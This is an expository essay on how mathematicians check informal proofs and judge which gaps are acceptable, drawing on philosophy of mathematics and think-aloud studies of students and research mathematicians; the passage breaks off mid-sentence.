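# How mathematicians validate proofs and why they accept proofs with gaps

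## What a proof on paper leaves out, and what it means to validate one

A mathematical proof is a deductive argument that starts from axioms, definitions and earlier theorems and ends at the statement it proves. Once mathematicians accept a proof, they treat its theorem as settled and build on it without checking the proof again. Before that, someone has to check it, such as a journal referee, a colleague, a lecturer grading homework, or the author on a second reading. This checking, called proof validation, consists of reading a purported proof (a text offered as a proof, whether or not it succeeds) to decide whether it proves its theorem.

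Much of the reasoning that connects the lines of a proof is not on the page. Authors leave steps out, and readers fill them in to check that each line follows from the lines above it. A reader's verdict on whether the proof is valid therefore rests partly on reasoning that the reader supplied.

### Formal proofs and ordinary ones

A formal proof leaves nothing out. It is a derivation in a fixed logical language, in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by an explicit rule. For example, one rule allows the line "B" after the lines "A" and "if A then B". Checking a formal proof takes no mathematical insight, so a computer can do it by comparing each line with the rules. Proof assistants, such as Lean, Isabelle and Coq, are programs for writing and checking formal proofs. The user enters the definitions, the theorem and the proof in the program's language, often with the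 help of routines that search for small steps. The program accepts the proof only if every step reduces to its rules. A person still has to judge whether the formal statement matches the theorem the mathematician had in mind.

Few if any published proofs have this form, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-Deductive Methods in Mathematics*. They mix ordinary language with mathematical and logical symbols. Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, calls them informal approximations to formal proofs and says authors only hint at many steps or omit them, perhaps with a note that "it is easy to see that" the next statement holds. One reason for these gaps is that a strict formal derivation of most theorems would be impractically long. Inglis and Alcock, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, therefore treat gaps as a necessary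 feature of proofs on paper.

Many mathematicians regard the difference between a proof on paper and a formal proof as one of convenience. Hamami (2019), in *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, describes this view as almost an orthodoxy and traces it to Bourbaki, the collective pseudonym of a group of mostly French mathematicians. Bourbaki thought that translating a proof into a formal language would take little more than patience. On this account, to doubt a proof is to doubt that anyone could translate it. Mathematicians settle the doubt by rewriting the text more and more formally until general opinion holds that going further would be superfluous. That point is a matter of their judgement, and it comes well before the proof is fully formal.

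### Validation as a kind of reading

The term "validation" in this sense comes from the mathematics educators Annie and John Selden. In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts* (2003), they use it to mean reading a proof to determine whether it is correct, together with the mental processes involved. A validation is often much longer and more complicated than the written proof. The reader asks and answers questions, recalls definitions, looks up other theorems, and constructs sub-proofs, which are small proofs that justify a single step. Some of this is unconscious, which makes it hard to study.

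Selden and Selden particularly emphasize assent, which means consciously agreeing with a line, if only for an instant. The inference behind that agreement may be quick and complex. A reader who merely lets the words pass by in inner speech has not assented. Selden and Selden count such passive reading as an error of validation, even when the proof is correct and the reader believes it, because the reader has not tested that part of the proof.

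Reading a proof to understand it is different from validating it. A student reading a textbook normally assumes that its proofs are valid because they are in a textbook, and tries to see how they work. Inglis and Alcock note that, for this reason, people's behaviour may differ considerably between the two kinds of reading. Someone validating a proof tries to set its source aside. Selden and Selden compare this to a theatre audience suspending disbelief, except that the mathematician suspends belief, and may still read a well-known author's proof as though the theorem were in question, even when confident that it is true.

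A validation can also produce a new text, with extra calculations and sub-proofs written in. Selden and Selden observe that if this expanded version is correct, mathematicians tend to deem the original correct too, at least in some general sense. This habit conflates whether anyone has now established the theorem with whether the original author did. A correct expanded proof establishes the theorem, but the reader supplied some of its reasoning, which the original author may never have thought of.

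### Warrants

A warrant, a term from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on argument, is whatever justifies the move from earlier statements to a new one. In the step "n is even, so n² is even", the warrant is the general principle that an even number times any integer is even. Authors often leave warrants unstated, especially when they think them easy to guess.

In 2005, Keith Weber and Lara Alcock analyzed what a reader must do to check a proof line by line. In Inglis and Alcock's summary, the reader has to notice that a step needs a warrant, infer the warrant the author intended, and judge whether it is mathematically valid. Some lines, such as "Let k be an integer", only introduce notation and need no warrant. In *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, Weber adds that the reader must work out which earlier statements the new one rests on, and must ask whether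 the warrant is acceptable to the mathematical community as well as whether it is true. Weber also says that the 2005 analysis was theoretical. It describes what a sound check of a step would require, and observation is needed to learn whether skilled readers actually work that way.

### A worked example

Selden and Selden reprint four student arguments for the theorem that, for any positive integer n, if n² is a multiple of 3, then n is a multiple of 3. One of them, paraphrased, goes as follows.

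1. Let n be an integer with n² = 3x, for some integer x.
2. Then 3 divides n².
3. Since n² = 3x, n·n = 3x.
4. Thus 3 divides n.
5. Therefore, if n² is a multiple of 3, n is a multiple of 3.

Line 1 is a reasonable start, apart from the missing word "positive". Lines 2 and 3 repeat line 1 in other notation, and line 5 repeats the theorem. Line 4 is the only other step, and the lines above it give no reason for it.

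A validator must first notice that the word "thus" marks an inference, which is easy to miss because the algebra just before it is correct. The validator must then find a warrant, a principle that leads from n·n = 3x to "3 divides n". The natural candidate is Euclid's lemma, which says that a prime number dividing a product of two integers divides at least one of them. The prime here is 3 and both factors are n, so 3 divides n. Finally, the validator must judge the warrant. Euclid's lemma is a standard theorem and 3 is prime, so the step holds.

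Has the student proved the theorem, then? Selden and Selden think not, because to fill the gap "would amount to proving the theorem". It is easy to see what they mean. Put 3 for the prime and n for both factors in Euclid's lemma, and the result is the theorem itself. A reader who prefers not to cite the lemma can construct a sub-proof. Every integer that is not a multiple of 3 has the form 3k + 1 or 3k + 2, and

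(3k + 1)² = 3(3k² + 2k) + 1,

(3k + 2)² = 3(3k² + 4k + 1) + 1.

Neither square is a multiple of 3, so if n² is a multiple of 3, n must be too. But this sub-proof proves the whole theorem without using any of the student's five lines. Another of the four students wrote more or less the same argument, and it is the only one of the four that Selden and Selden accept.

In a research paper on number theory the jump from "3 divides n²" to "3 divides n" would trouble nobody, since every reader knows Euclid's lemma. In an exercise whose whole purpose is to prove that jump, it is a serious omission. The mathematics is the same in both places, and what has changed is how much the author may take for granted. (Weber later put the student's argument to eight research mathematicians.)

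Changing every 3 in the argument to a 4 gives: "Let n² = 4x. Then 4 divides n². Since n² = 4x, n·n = 4x. Thus 4 divides n." This reads as smoothly as before, and the first three lines are still sound, but the conclusion is false. If n = 2, then n² = 4, so the first three lines are true with x = 1, but 4 does not divide 2.

The step is sound for 3 because 3 is prime, a property 4 lacks, but neither version mentions prime numbers. In Lean the difference would show immediately, because the lemma that justifies the step requires a proof that the divisor is prime, which exists for 3 but not for 4.

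With 6 in place of 3, the conclusion is true, because 6 divides n whenever it divides n². But 6 is not prime, and a reader who inferred the warrant "if 6 divides a product, it divides one of the factors" would be relying on a false statement, since 6 divides 2·3 but divides neither 2 nor 3. A correct warrant needs more steps: 2 and 3 each divide n² and are prime, so each divides n, and therefore 6 does. A reader who checked only whether line 4 was true would accept the argument without learning whether its author had the correct warrant or the false one.

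### Kinds of gap

Line 4 is a gap, a place where the author asserts a statement without the reasoning that would derive it from what came before. Gaps are hard to define more exactly. For fully formal systems, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a gap as a line that does not follow from earlier lines and axioms by an explicitly stated rule. An argument with a gap can still be valid. For example, "2 + 2 = 4, hence there are infinitely many primes" is valid because its conclusion cannot be false, but it has an enormous gap.

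The definition of a gap is hard to extend to ordinary proofs. Hamami, in *Mathematical Rigor, Proof Gap and the Validity of Mathematical Inference*, tries three versions. The first counts as a gap any step for which the author has not given a formal derivation. Nearly every published proof is then full of gaps, including those that mathematicians regard as having none. The second counts only steps for which no formal derivation exists. A proof could then consist of the axioms followed immediately by the prime number theorem (a deep result on how thinly the primes are spread) and have no gaps, since a formal derivation exists in Isabelle. The third counts steps that nobody could *routinely* formalise. Hamami thinks this is closest to what defenders of the orthodox view intend, but finds no clear meaning for "routinely". Experience with proof assistants suggests that turning an ordinary proof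 into a formal one is almost never routine.

The philosopher Don Fallis took a different approach in 2003, which both Hamami and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quote. Fallis starts from basic mathematical inferences, the steps the mathematical community lets an author use without further argument. What counts as basic therefore depends on the community and can change. Hamami gives the example of Euclid, whose readers for two thousand years accepted inferences from diagrams that mathematicians now count as gaps.

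Fallis then sorts gaps by what the author had in mind. An inferential gap occurs when the sequence of statements the author has in mind is not a proof. Someone leaves such a gap if they write the argument with 4 because they believe that any number dividing a product must divide one of the factors. Spelling out every step would make the mistake easier to find but would not repair the gap.

An enthymematic gap occurs when the author has a sequence of steps in mind but does not write them all down. For example, a number theorist leaves such a gap by writing "3 divides n², so 3 divides n" while thinking of Euclid's lemma but not stating it. Hamami considers this a shortfall in the communication of the proof, not in the reasoning. The author has worked out the missing steps, and a reader with the usual background can easily reconstruct them.

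A proof has an untraversed gap, in Fallis's definition, when the author has not tried to verify directly that each statement follows from previous ones by basic inferences. Suppose someone proves the theorem about 3 by cases, works out (3k + 1)² in full, and writes that the case of 3k + 2 "is similar" without doing the algebra. That claim is right, but if the author had also guessed that (3k + 2)² leaves remainder 2 on division by 3, to match the 2 in 3k + 2, the guess would have been wrong, since the remainder is 1. An author who leaves an untraversed gap can't know whether it hides a mistake.

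Now suppose that the referee takes "is similar" on trust, and so does everyone who later uses the theorem. The gap is then "universally untraversed", meaning that no mathematician has ever worked through the missing steps. Someone would soon fill in two lines of algebra, but Fallis argues that universally untraversed gaps are not unusual in real mathematics and that mathematicians at least sometimes accept proofs containing them. Philosophers dispute whether mathematicians are right to accept such proofs. It is better established that gaps in proofs can go unnoticed for years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that researchers found gaps they had to fill when they translated the proofs of the four-colour theorem and the odd order theorem for proof assistants.

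A reader usually cannot tell from the page which kind of gap is there. "Thus 3 divides n" looks the same whether the author was thinking of Euclid's lemma, of a false principle, or of nothing in particular. We also can't tell much about what a reader checked from the fact that they accepted the step. One reader may have recalled the lemma, another may have worked through the cases, and a third may have already known the theorem and moved on. *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* (Weber and Mejia-Ramos, 2011) lists several ways that mathematicians read a proof, including going through it line by line, going through it part by part, and relying on the authority of other mathematicians who have read it. All these readers could accept the step, but for very different reasons, and most would have little reason to believe that the author knew why it holds.

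## Philosophical accounts of when a gap is acceptable

If Fallis is right, mathematicians sometimes accept proofs with steps that nobody has worked through. Whether they should do so depends on what a proof is for. If it only has to show that a formal derivation exists, it can omit any steps that someone could fill in, but to convince a sceptical stranger, it can omit only those the stranger could fill in. Philosophers have defended versions of both ideas, as well as the view that a proof is whatever mathematicians accept as one.

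### The standard view

The American mathematician Saunders Mac Lane held much the same view as Bourbaki. He wrote that a proof in practice is a sketch detailed enough that turning it into a derivation from the axioms of set theory would be routine. Hamami calls this the standard view and tries to state it precisely, which neither its defenders nor its critics had done.

One difficulty with Mac Lane's version is that most mathematicians have never formalised a proof, so it is unclear how they could tell that one would be routine to formalise. Hamami addresses this by splitting the view into three claims.

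1. Mathematicians judge a proof rigorous when a typical trained reader could check every step with the knowledge that people in the field share.
2. A proof ought to be one that a routine procedure would turn into a formal proof.
3. Any proof that passes the readers' check in claim 1 also meets the standard in claim 2.

Readers therefore never have to think about formal proofs. They check the steps, and if claim 3 holds, a formal proof must exist.

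Under claim 1, a reader who cannot see at once that a step is valid fills the gap by breaking the step into smaller ones until each is immediate. Hamami's example is a textbook proof that √2 is irrational, which passes from "a² is even" to "a is even" without comment. A student who does not see why must prove that implication. Filling a gap is thus the same task as proving a small theorem. Hamami requires that the method of finding the missing steps be common knowledge in the field and work in a reasonable amount of time. Otherwise an author could leave out a lemma that takes days to prove and still have a rigorous proof.

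Hamami argues for claim 3 from the way training lets mathematicians take in one step what once needed a proof. A student who has proved that n is even whenever n² is even can then go directly from "X² is even" to "X is even". Mathematicians collect a large stock of such rules, each of which abbreviates a derivation from rules learned earlier. Someone could replace each rule with its derivation, starting with the most recently learned, and after finitely many rounds only basic logic and axioms would be left, which proof assistants can already handle. If his picture of training is right, it also answers the worry of the philosophers Yehuda Rav and Alan Weir that filling in intermediate steps might never end. *Rigour and proof* (Tatton-Brown, 2020) takes up this worry too.

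Many critics have pointed out that formalising a proof is hard. The logician John Alan Robinson wrote in 1997 that it usually takes considerable ingenuity and feels like a fresh mathematical problem. Hamami replies that Mac Lane and Bourbaki meant a translation that an algorithm could carry out, and an algorithm can be very laborious to follow. This answers Robinson's objection as stated, but I doubt it would have satisfied him, because the first stage of Hamami's algorithm is the reader's own search for the missing steps. Anyone who thinks this search takes ingenuity will not agree that the translation is algorithmic.

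The rules themselves are also open to doubt. Tatton-Brown, following several earlier authors, argues that mathematicians do not work from any list of rules that one could specify in advance, because their inferences are too varied and new proofs often contain new kinds of inference. For this reason, Tatton-Brown does not expect an account like Hamami's to succeed. Hamami partly answers this objection in a reply to the philosopher Brendan Larvor, who had pointed out that Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes relies on a fact about numbers, that a number greater than 1 which divides n cannot divide n + 1. Hamami counts this fact as one more rule, even though it applies only to natural numbers. A new kind of step is also consistent with the account if readers can break it into familiar ones. Hamami agrees that it would count against the account if readers accepted a step whole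 although nothing in their training supplied a rule for it.

Tatton-Brown prefers a looser formula from the philosopher John Burgess, that a proof must present enough steps to convince readers that a full breakdown into obvious steps is possible in principle. This leaves open where that conviction comes from and why anyone should rely on it. Tatton-Brown looks for the answer in how students learn to prove things, starting with textbook proofs that include nearly every logical step. On this account, valid proofs are always formalisable, but only as a consequence of the standards mathematicians learn, and nobody has to check for it.

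### Derivations in the background

In 2004, the philosopher Jody Azzouni proposed a different link between ordinary and formal proofs. He argued that an ordinary proof indicates a formal derivation but is not a sketch or abbreviation of it. In his view, this explains why mathematicians agree remarkably often about whether a proof works, because a machine can check a formal derivation, which leaves little room for disagreement.

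The derivations are far too long for anyone to take in, and mathematicians rarely see one, so derivations can hardly explain why mathematicians agree. In notes to *Does Reason Evolve?*, Azzouni recalls realising in 2005 that none of his proposals would make derivations accessible enough, which led him to stop using them to explain rigour and agreement. He kept derivations as a standard, holding that mathematicians would stop regarding a proof as successful if it became clear that no formal argument could reproduce its reasoning.

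Tanswell's *A problem with the dependence of informal proofs on formal proofs* raises another objection to both Mac Lane's view and Azzouni's, which is that an ordinary proof matches too many formal ones. One of its examples is the proof that 31 dominoes cannot cover a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners cut off. The missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, but every domino covers one of each. People have formalised this three-line argument in very different ways. One version uses sets of coordinates, another builds up the possible tilings by an inductive definition, and another treats the board as a machine that changes state as dominoes are placed. A defender of either view would have to say which formal proof makes the ordinary one correct, and what stops an ordinary proof from matching both a correct formal proof and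 an incorrect one.

The last question matters for gaps because two readers can expand the same text differently. In the earlier argument about 6, one reader could fill the gap with the correct warrant and another with the false one. Hamami replies to Tanswell that the relevant formal proofs are those that the routine translation produces, and that these are correct whenever readers have correctly judged the ordinary proof to be rigorous. That is true, but it assumes that readers have judged correctly. To do so, they must find the right warrant, and the existence of a formal proof does not help them find it.

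Rav objects that derivations lose what makes proofs valuable. Mathematicians reason from what their statements mean, and he argues that a derivation keeps only the form of the statements, from which nobody could recover the meaning. Proofs also teach methods. Someone who reads the chessboard argument learns to colour a board and count, and can use the same method on other tiling problems. A computer could prove the same theorem by trying every arrangement of dominoes, but the reader would learn no such method from it.

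Azzouni answers that formal languages have meanings too. *Does Reason Evolve?* notes that Frege, Russell and Whitehead regarded the formulas of their systems as meaningful from the start, and that treating them as empty strings came later. This answers the point about meaning better than the point about methods. Hamami's reply covers both by comparing formalising a proof to compiling a computer program. Machine code runs even though nobody expects to learn from it how the program works. Similarly, the existence of a derivation could guarantee that a proof is correct even if nobody would learn anything from reading the derivation. I think this is right, and that Rav therefore has a good point about why mathematicians read proofs but a weaker one about what makes them correct.

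### Transferable proofs

Easwaran's account starts from arguments that leave almost no room for doubt but that mathematicians refuse to call proofs. Michael Rabin's test for whether a number n is prime picks numbers below n at random and does a short calculation with each. If n is not prime, each pick has at least a three in four chance of showing it, so n has less than a one in 10³⁰ chance of passing fifty picks. A long published proof surely has a greater chance of containing a mistake. Yet mathematicians do not count the fifty calculations as a proof that n is prime, and Fallis had argued that they have no good reason to treat such evidence differently from proof.

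Easwaran thinks mathematicians do have a reason to reject probabilistic proofs. A reader can repeat the fifty calculations in a primality test but cannot check that the author picked the numbers at random, rather than searching for fifty that make a composite number pass. The reader therefore has to trust the author, which an ordinary proof does not require. Easwaran calls a proof transferable if a typical expert can become convinced of the theorem from the text and prior knowledge alone, and claims that every acceptable proof is transferable.

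A transferable proof can have gaps, as long as experts can see them and still be convinced. D'Alessandro, in *Transferable and Fixable Proofs*, calls these gaps benign. The reader must be able to see what is missing and need very little creativity to supply it. Filling the gap may still take effort, since even a fully written-out step can be hard to follow.

Very long proofs are a problem for this account. The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, has a proof too long for any one person to check. Joshua Habgood-Coote and Fenner Tanswell therefore suggest applying transferability to a community. The relevant experts would together become convinced by considering every step, although none of them could consider them all. This seems a reasonable extension, since the experts have to trust one another but not the author.

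### Proofs that need fixing

The proof of the classification also contains many known mistakes, and mathematicians suspect that there are more. They still call the result a theorem. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell attribute this to confidence that experts could repair any mistakes that turn up. They call a proof fixable if experts could correct its mistakes without developing significant new mathematics.

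D'Alessandro argues that this fact about mathematicians conflicts with Easwaran's claim. An error is substantive if a typical expert would not find the correction routine and immediately obvious, and fatal if it makes the argument incorrect as it stands. A broken proof has at least one error that is both.

1. Some acceptable proofs are broken but fixable.
2. A broken proof has fatal errors that take real work to find and correct.
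3. A proof with such errors is not transferable.
4. All acceptable proofs are transferable.

These claims cannot all be true, and claim 2 is little more than a definition. D'Alessandro considers ways of keeping claim 4 and rejects each one.

A proof can be both broken and fixable. Someone might object that a real repair is always new mathematics, but seeing how to use a known technique is different from inventing one. One of D'Alessandro's examples is Camille Jordan's proof that a closed curve that does not cross itself divides the plane into exactly two parts. The proof had a bad reputation for decades, but many mathematicians now consider its flaws modest and repairable. Another example is Grigori Perelman's papers on the Poincaré conjecture, a 1904 statement about three-dimensional spaces. The papers contained incorrect statements and incomplete arguments, but the mathematicians who checked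 them found no problems that Perelman's own methods could not correct.

D'Alessandro answers the possible objection that mathematicians don't accept such proofs by citing the classification, along with surveys and interviews in which editors and referees describe much less than complete checking.

D'Alessandro rejects the remaining argument that broken proofs are transferable, which is that a fixable mistake is much like a benign gap because both leave the reader some work to do. The reply seems to me the most useful part of the paper for thinking about gaps. The reader can see what is missing in a benign gap, but must first notice a mistake, which the author failed to do after going through the argument many times. The reader must then search for a repair that may not exist. Passing the job to a community does not help, because the proof is still broken however many people read it.

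D'Alessandro concludes that claim 4 is false, but agrees with Easwaran that a competent reader must in principle be able to check every step of a proof, a requirement that probabilistic proofs fail. For D'Alessandro, an acceptable proof only has to be corrigible, meaning that it is correct in outline and the community could fix any flaws. It does not also have to contain everything an expert needs to recognise it as correct.

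The words "correct in outline" exclude some proofs that are fixable. For example, an imaginary calculus student called Alice half remembers the proof of the intermediate value theorem and writes a few confused lines that resemble it. Her proof is fixable because any calculus teacher could repair it without inventing new mathematics. But nobody would accept it, even if no other proof of the theorem existed, because it has no workable plan.

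A defender of Easwaran could say that people often break norms, so transferability could still be the norm even if mathematicians occasionally accept a broken proof. D'Alessandro replies that they accept such proofs often and openly, apparently without anyone minding. The Perelman case seems weaker evidence for this than D'Alessandro suggests, because other mathematicians spent years working out the details. Perhaps the community accepted the worked-out version as establishing the theorem and credited Perelman for the ideas. Credit for a proof is a poor guide to whether the theorem has been established, or whether the credited author established it. The classification of finite simple groups is stronger evidence for D'Alessandro, since group theorists already rely on the result even though the repairs are far from complete.

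D'Alessandro also thinks mathematicians are right to settle for corrigibility. In 2020 the median time from submission to acceptance was more than a year and a half at several leading journals, and much stricter checking might bring publishing to a halt. Important results get further scrutiny later, when people rewrite and adapt the proofs. Mistakes in unimportant papers may never be corrected, but few people build on them. This is a sensible defence of how a community divides its time, but it is less helpful to someone who needs to know whether a particular proof is correct.

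### Proof as what mathematicians accept

The mathematicians Yuri Manin and William Thurston gave the community a larger role. For Manin, an argument becomes a proof when mathematicians accept it as one. Thurston emphasised that confidence in a theorem rests largely on a community of people who understand the subject and have thought the ideas through. On the strongest version of this view, whether a gap is acceptable depends only on whether the people who know the field accept it.

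The most obvious objection is that experts in the field can be wrong. They accepted Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years until someone found the mistake. It would be odd to say that Kempe had a proof during those years and then lost it. A supporter can reply that acceptance is always provisional and that Kempe's argument never met the community's own standards. But then a proof is whatever meets those standards, and someone has to specify them.

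Weber, in *Proof as a cluster concept in mathematical practice*, makes a similar objection to defining proofs as the kind of thing that mathematicians read and write. The definition does not specify what these texts have in common, so it does not help a teacher. Nothing in it would prevent the teacher from telling students to write their proofs in LaTeX, the typesetting system that mathematicians use.

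Weber instead treats proof as a cluster of properties, none of which alone defines it. A typical proof is convincing, deductive and short enough for a person to understand. It uses a notation with agreed rules, other mathematicians approve it, and a reader can fill in every gap. Arguments with all of these properties are uncontroversial, but mathematicians disagree about arguments with only some of them. For example, the *American Mathematical Monthly* published a formula for π whose entire proof was a Mathematica command. The result is convincing enough if one trusts the program, but a reader has little hope of filling the gap by hand. When Weber surveyed 108 mathematicians, they largely agreed about a typical proof and a plainly bad one, but disagreed about cases in between.

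The cluster view describes these disagreements well, but it does not settle them or provide a way to decide whether to accept a proof that lacks one of the properties.

### A step the author never worked out

Suppose a mathematician proves a lemma in odd dimensions and writes that the even-dimensional case is similar, without having tried it. The claim is true, and a specialist could prove it in half an hour by standard methods.

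All these accounts can accept the gap. A formal derivation exists, which is enough for Mac Lane and for Azzouni's standard. The methods are common knowledge and half an hour is a reasonable time, so the proof is rigorous in Hamami's sense. Rav describes getting stuck at a step and working through it with pencil and paper as a normal part of reading mathematics, and nothing in his view rules that out here. An expert can become convinced without trusting the author, so the proof can still be transferable. There is no mistake to repair, so the gap is no obstacle to fixability or corrigibility. On accounts that appeal to the community, the gap is acceptable if specialists let it pass, and Fallis thinks they sometimes do.

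On these accounts, whether a gap is acceptable depends on what readers could do with the text or on whether they accept it, not on what the author did. The verdicts would be the same if the author had worked out the even-dimensional case and left it out.

Hamami does describe a test that this author would fail. In the "rigor game", one mathematician claims that a proof is rigorous, and a challenger may ask how they know any premise or why any step follows. The defender may use only what they knew and had checked before making the claim. Our author would lose when asked about the even-dimensional case, having nothing to report. Hamami introduces the game to support the standard view, but it also separates the two questions about the lemma. A reader who fills the gap has established the lemma, but the author had not done so and was not entitled to call the proof rigorous.

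The philosopher Mark Steiner proposed an older test that is more lenient toward authors and gave Hamami the idea for the game. Steiner imagines a mathematician working with a logician who is brilliant at manipulating symbols but has no mathematical creativity. The mathematician knows a proof if the two of them could produce a formal proof together, with the logician supplying no premises. The author passes if the even-dimensional case needs only calculation, which the logician can presumably do, but fails if it needs an idea that the author never had.

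The accounts disagree if the example is changed so that the even-dimensional case is not similar. In this version, the obvious adaptation fails, and a specialist would need a week and a clever use of known techniques to prove the case. The proof is no longer rigorous in Hamami's sense, and it is not transferable. But it is still fixable, and on D'Alessandro's account it is acceptable if the rest of the plan is sound. The community may well accept it too, at least until somebody tries to prove the even-dimensional case.

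In the original example, then, the text was acceptable and the author, who had not checked, was lucky. Tanswell (2024), in *Mathematical Rigour and Informal Proof*, argues that no single account of rigour serves every purpose. One account he considers useful treats rigour as an intellectual virtue, a quality of people. On that account, we could say that the proof was fine but the author was careless, which seems natural.

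Arguments like these can establish when it would be reasonable to accept a gap. For example, an expert who has filled a gap from common knowledge in half an hour has good reason to accept the step. But the arguments don't show that experts do fill such gaps, or that they would notice if one was going to take a week. Hamami says that claim 1, about how mathematicians judge proofs, is an empirical claim that still needs direct evidence. Weber's survey offers a little evidence. Asked to imagine hearing that someone called Smith had proved an old conjecture, mathematicians put the chance that they could fill every gap in Smith's proof at 78 per cent on average, and only 13 per cent of them were sure they could. But these are predictions about a proof nobody had seen, so researchers would still need to watch mathematicians read a real proof to find out what they do.

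## Think-aloud studies: how mathematicians check a step

In a think-aloud study, a researcher records people saying what they are thinking while they work on a task. When the task is to check a proof, the recording captures more than the verdict, such as a doubt about one line or a quick calculation that settles it. Researchers used this method with students before they used it with mathematicians.

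### Students

Selden and Selden gave their four student arguments about multiples of 3 to eight undergraduates majoring in mathematics or secondary mathematics education. All eight were a few weeks into a course on writing proofs, and the course instructor interviewed each for about an hour. The students first tried to prove the theorem themselves, and two succeeded. They then judged the arguments one at a time, and finally looked at all four again.

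On first reading, the students got 15 of the 32 judgments right, which Selden and Selden describe as about what guessing would achieve. This is a little harsh, because nine of the other answers were "unsure", and the students were right in 15 of the 23 cases where they gave a verdict. By the end, when "unsure" was no longer an option, they got 26 of the 32 right. The instructor never told them whether an argument was a proof but kept asking questions, and Selden and Selden think this accounts for much of the improvement.

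On their own, the students mostly found small errors, such as a letter used with two meanings or a slip in the algebra. They were worse at noticing that an argument had the wrong overall structure. One of the four arguments assumes in its second line that n is a multiple of 3, which is what it has to prove. On first reading, four students accepted this argument and two rejected it. One student wrote that it was the easiest of the four to understand.

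The students did sometimes notice gaps. A student whom Selden and Selden call KC stopped at the jump to "3 divides n", tried to write in the missing steps, and could not. She tentatively decided that the argument was not a proof. This was the answer Selden and Selden wanted, but KC reached it because she could not see how the line followed, not because she had thought of Euclid's lemma and decided that the student author should have cited it.

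Lara Alcock and Keith Weber found a similar problem in another study from 2005, which Weber summarises. They asked thirteen mathematics majors to check a flawed proof in real analysis, the theory behind calculus. Six students rejected the proof, but only two did so for a sound mathematical reason, so counting verdicts alone would overstate how well the students checked it.

### Eight mathematicians and eight arguments

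Weber published the corresponding study of mathematicians in 2008. The participants were eight professors at a regional university in the southern United States, all active in research and experienced in refereeing. None was a number theorist, though two algebraists and a combinatorialist used number theory in their work.

Weber first gave the mathematicians the same four student arguments and told them that students in an introductory proof course had written these. Most finished all four in under ten minutes. He then gave them four harder arguments and asked them to read these as if a mathematician had submitted them to an expository journal. Two came from proofs published in the *American Mathematical Monthly*, a colleague of Weber's wrote another, and Weber made up the fourth, which is wrong. Five of the eight mathematicians ran out of time after the first two harder arguments. The letters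 in the table are Weber's.

| Argument | Valid | Invalid | No firm verdict | Not reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Multiples of 3, by a muddled split into odd and even | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| (b) Multiples of 3, by the cases 3k + 1 and 3k + 2 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (c) Multiples of 3, with the jump to "3 divides n" | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| (d) Multiples of 3, assuming the conclusion | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| (e) Odd perfect numbers | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
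| (f) Primes of the form 4k + 1 (made up, wrong) | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| (g) When 2ⁿ divides 3ⁿ − 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| (h) When −3 has a square root modulo a prime | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The mathematicians mostly agreed with one another and did much better than the students. The one who rejected (b) objected to the awkward writing in its first three lines.

All eight mathematicians rejected (f), which is the best evidence that they could catch a bad step. Its theorem, that infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 on division by 4, is true. The argument starts from the assumption that there are only finitely many such primes. Their product plus 4 also leaves remainder 1, and none of them divides it. The next step is the claim that any number leaving remainder 1 must have a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1, which would give a contradiction. This claim is false, since 21 leaves remainder 1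 but its prime factors, 3 and 7, both leave remainder 3. The rest of the argument is correct, and a tired reader might well miss the error. The mathematicians' rejection of (f) fits at least the second half of William Thurston's remark in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that people are not very good at checking formal correctness but quite good at detecting weaknesses.

Argument (e) is valid but gave them more trouble. Four of the eight could not confirm one of its steps. Three declined to give a verdict, and the fourth said the proof was probably valid but it would take more time to be sure. None of them treated a gap they could not fill as a mistake, whereas KC, in much the same position, had leaned towards rejecting the argument. The mathematicians believed they were reading a colleague's work, which may have made them more patient.

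### Checking the structure first

Seven of the eight mathematicians in Weber's study began each argument by working out what kind of proof it was, mostly from its assumptions. Mathematician E saw that the first line of (b) negated the conclusion, inferred that this was a proof by contradiction, and checked that the next line negated it correctly. Mathematician C noticed that (a) began by assuming that n² is odd, and looked down the page to make sure that the even case was covered too. The seven checked individual lines only after this step. The eighth, Mathematician A, went straight to the lines.

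The mathematicians could reject an argument at this first stage. Mathematician G reached the assumption in the second line of (d), said "Oh boy!", and declared the argument invalid. Selden and Selden had pointed out that an unwarranted assumption does no harm if the rest of the proof never uses it, but the mathematicians did not read on to check whether it was used. All eight rejected the argument, which half of the students had accepted on first reading.

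Several participants said they read a whole proof for the general idea before checking it, but Weber told Inglis and Alcock that the recordings contain no example of this.

### How they decided that a line follows

Weber then went through the transcripts one assertion at a time and counted 225 occasions on which a mathematician read a statement that could be right or wrong. The count excludes assumptions and lines that only introduce notation.

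| What the mathematician did | Occasions |
|---|---|
| Accepted it at once, without comment | 122 |
| Accepted it after constructing a sub-proof | 15 |
| Accepted it after an informal justification | 33 |
| Accepted it after seeing a pattern in several examples | 4 |
| Accepted it after seeing why one example worked | 7 |
| Accepted it after failing to find a counterexample | 6 |
| Accepted it after checking a single example | 2 |
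| Accepted it for some other reason | 10 |
| Rejected it | 20 |
| Could not decide | 6 |

More than half of the time, the mathematicians accepted a statement without saying why. They may have recalled a theorem, made a quick inference in their heads, or read on without really assenting to the statement, and we cannot tell which from a recording.

The 77 acceptances that came with some reasoning are more informative. All but six concern the harder arguments, and several of the transcripts Weber prints concern argument (e). Part of (e), outlined below, shows that a perfect number n cannot leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. A perfect number is one whose divisors, including the number itself, add up to twice the number. For example, 6 is perfect because 1 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 12.

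1. Suppose n leaves remainder 3 on division by 4. Then n is not a square.
2. The divisors of n therefore form pairs, d and n/d, with one below √n and the other above it.
3. In each pair, one divisor leaves remainder 1 on division by 4 and the other leaves remainder 3, so the two add up to a multiple of 4.
4. The sum of all the divisors is then a multiple of 4, but 2n is not, so n is not perfect.

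Mathematician A checked step 1 by constructing a sub-proof. An odd number has the form 2k + 1, and

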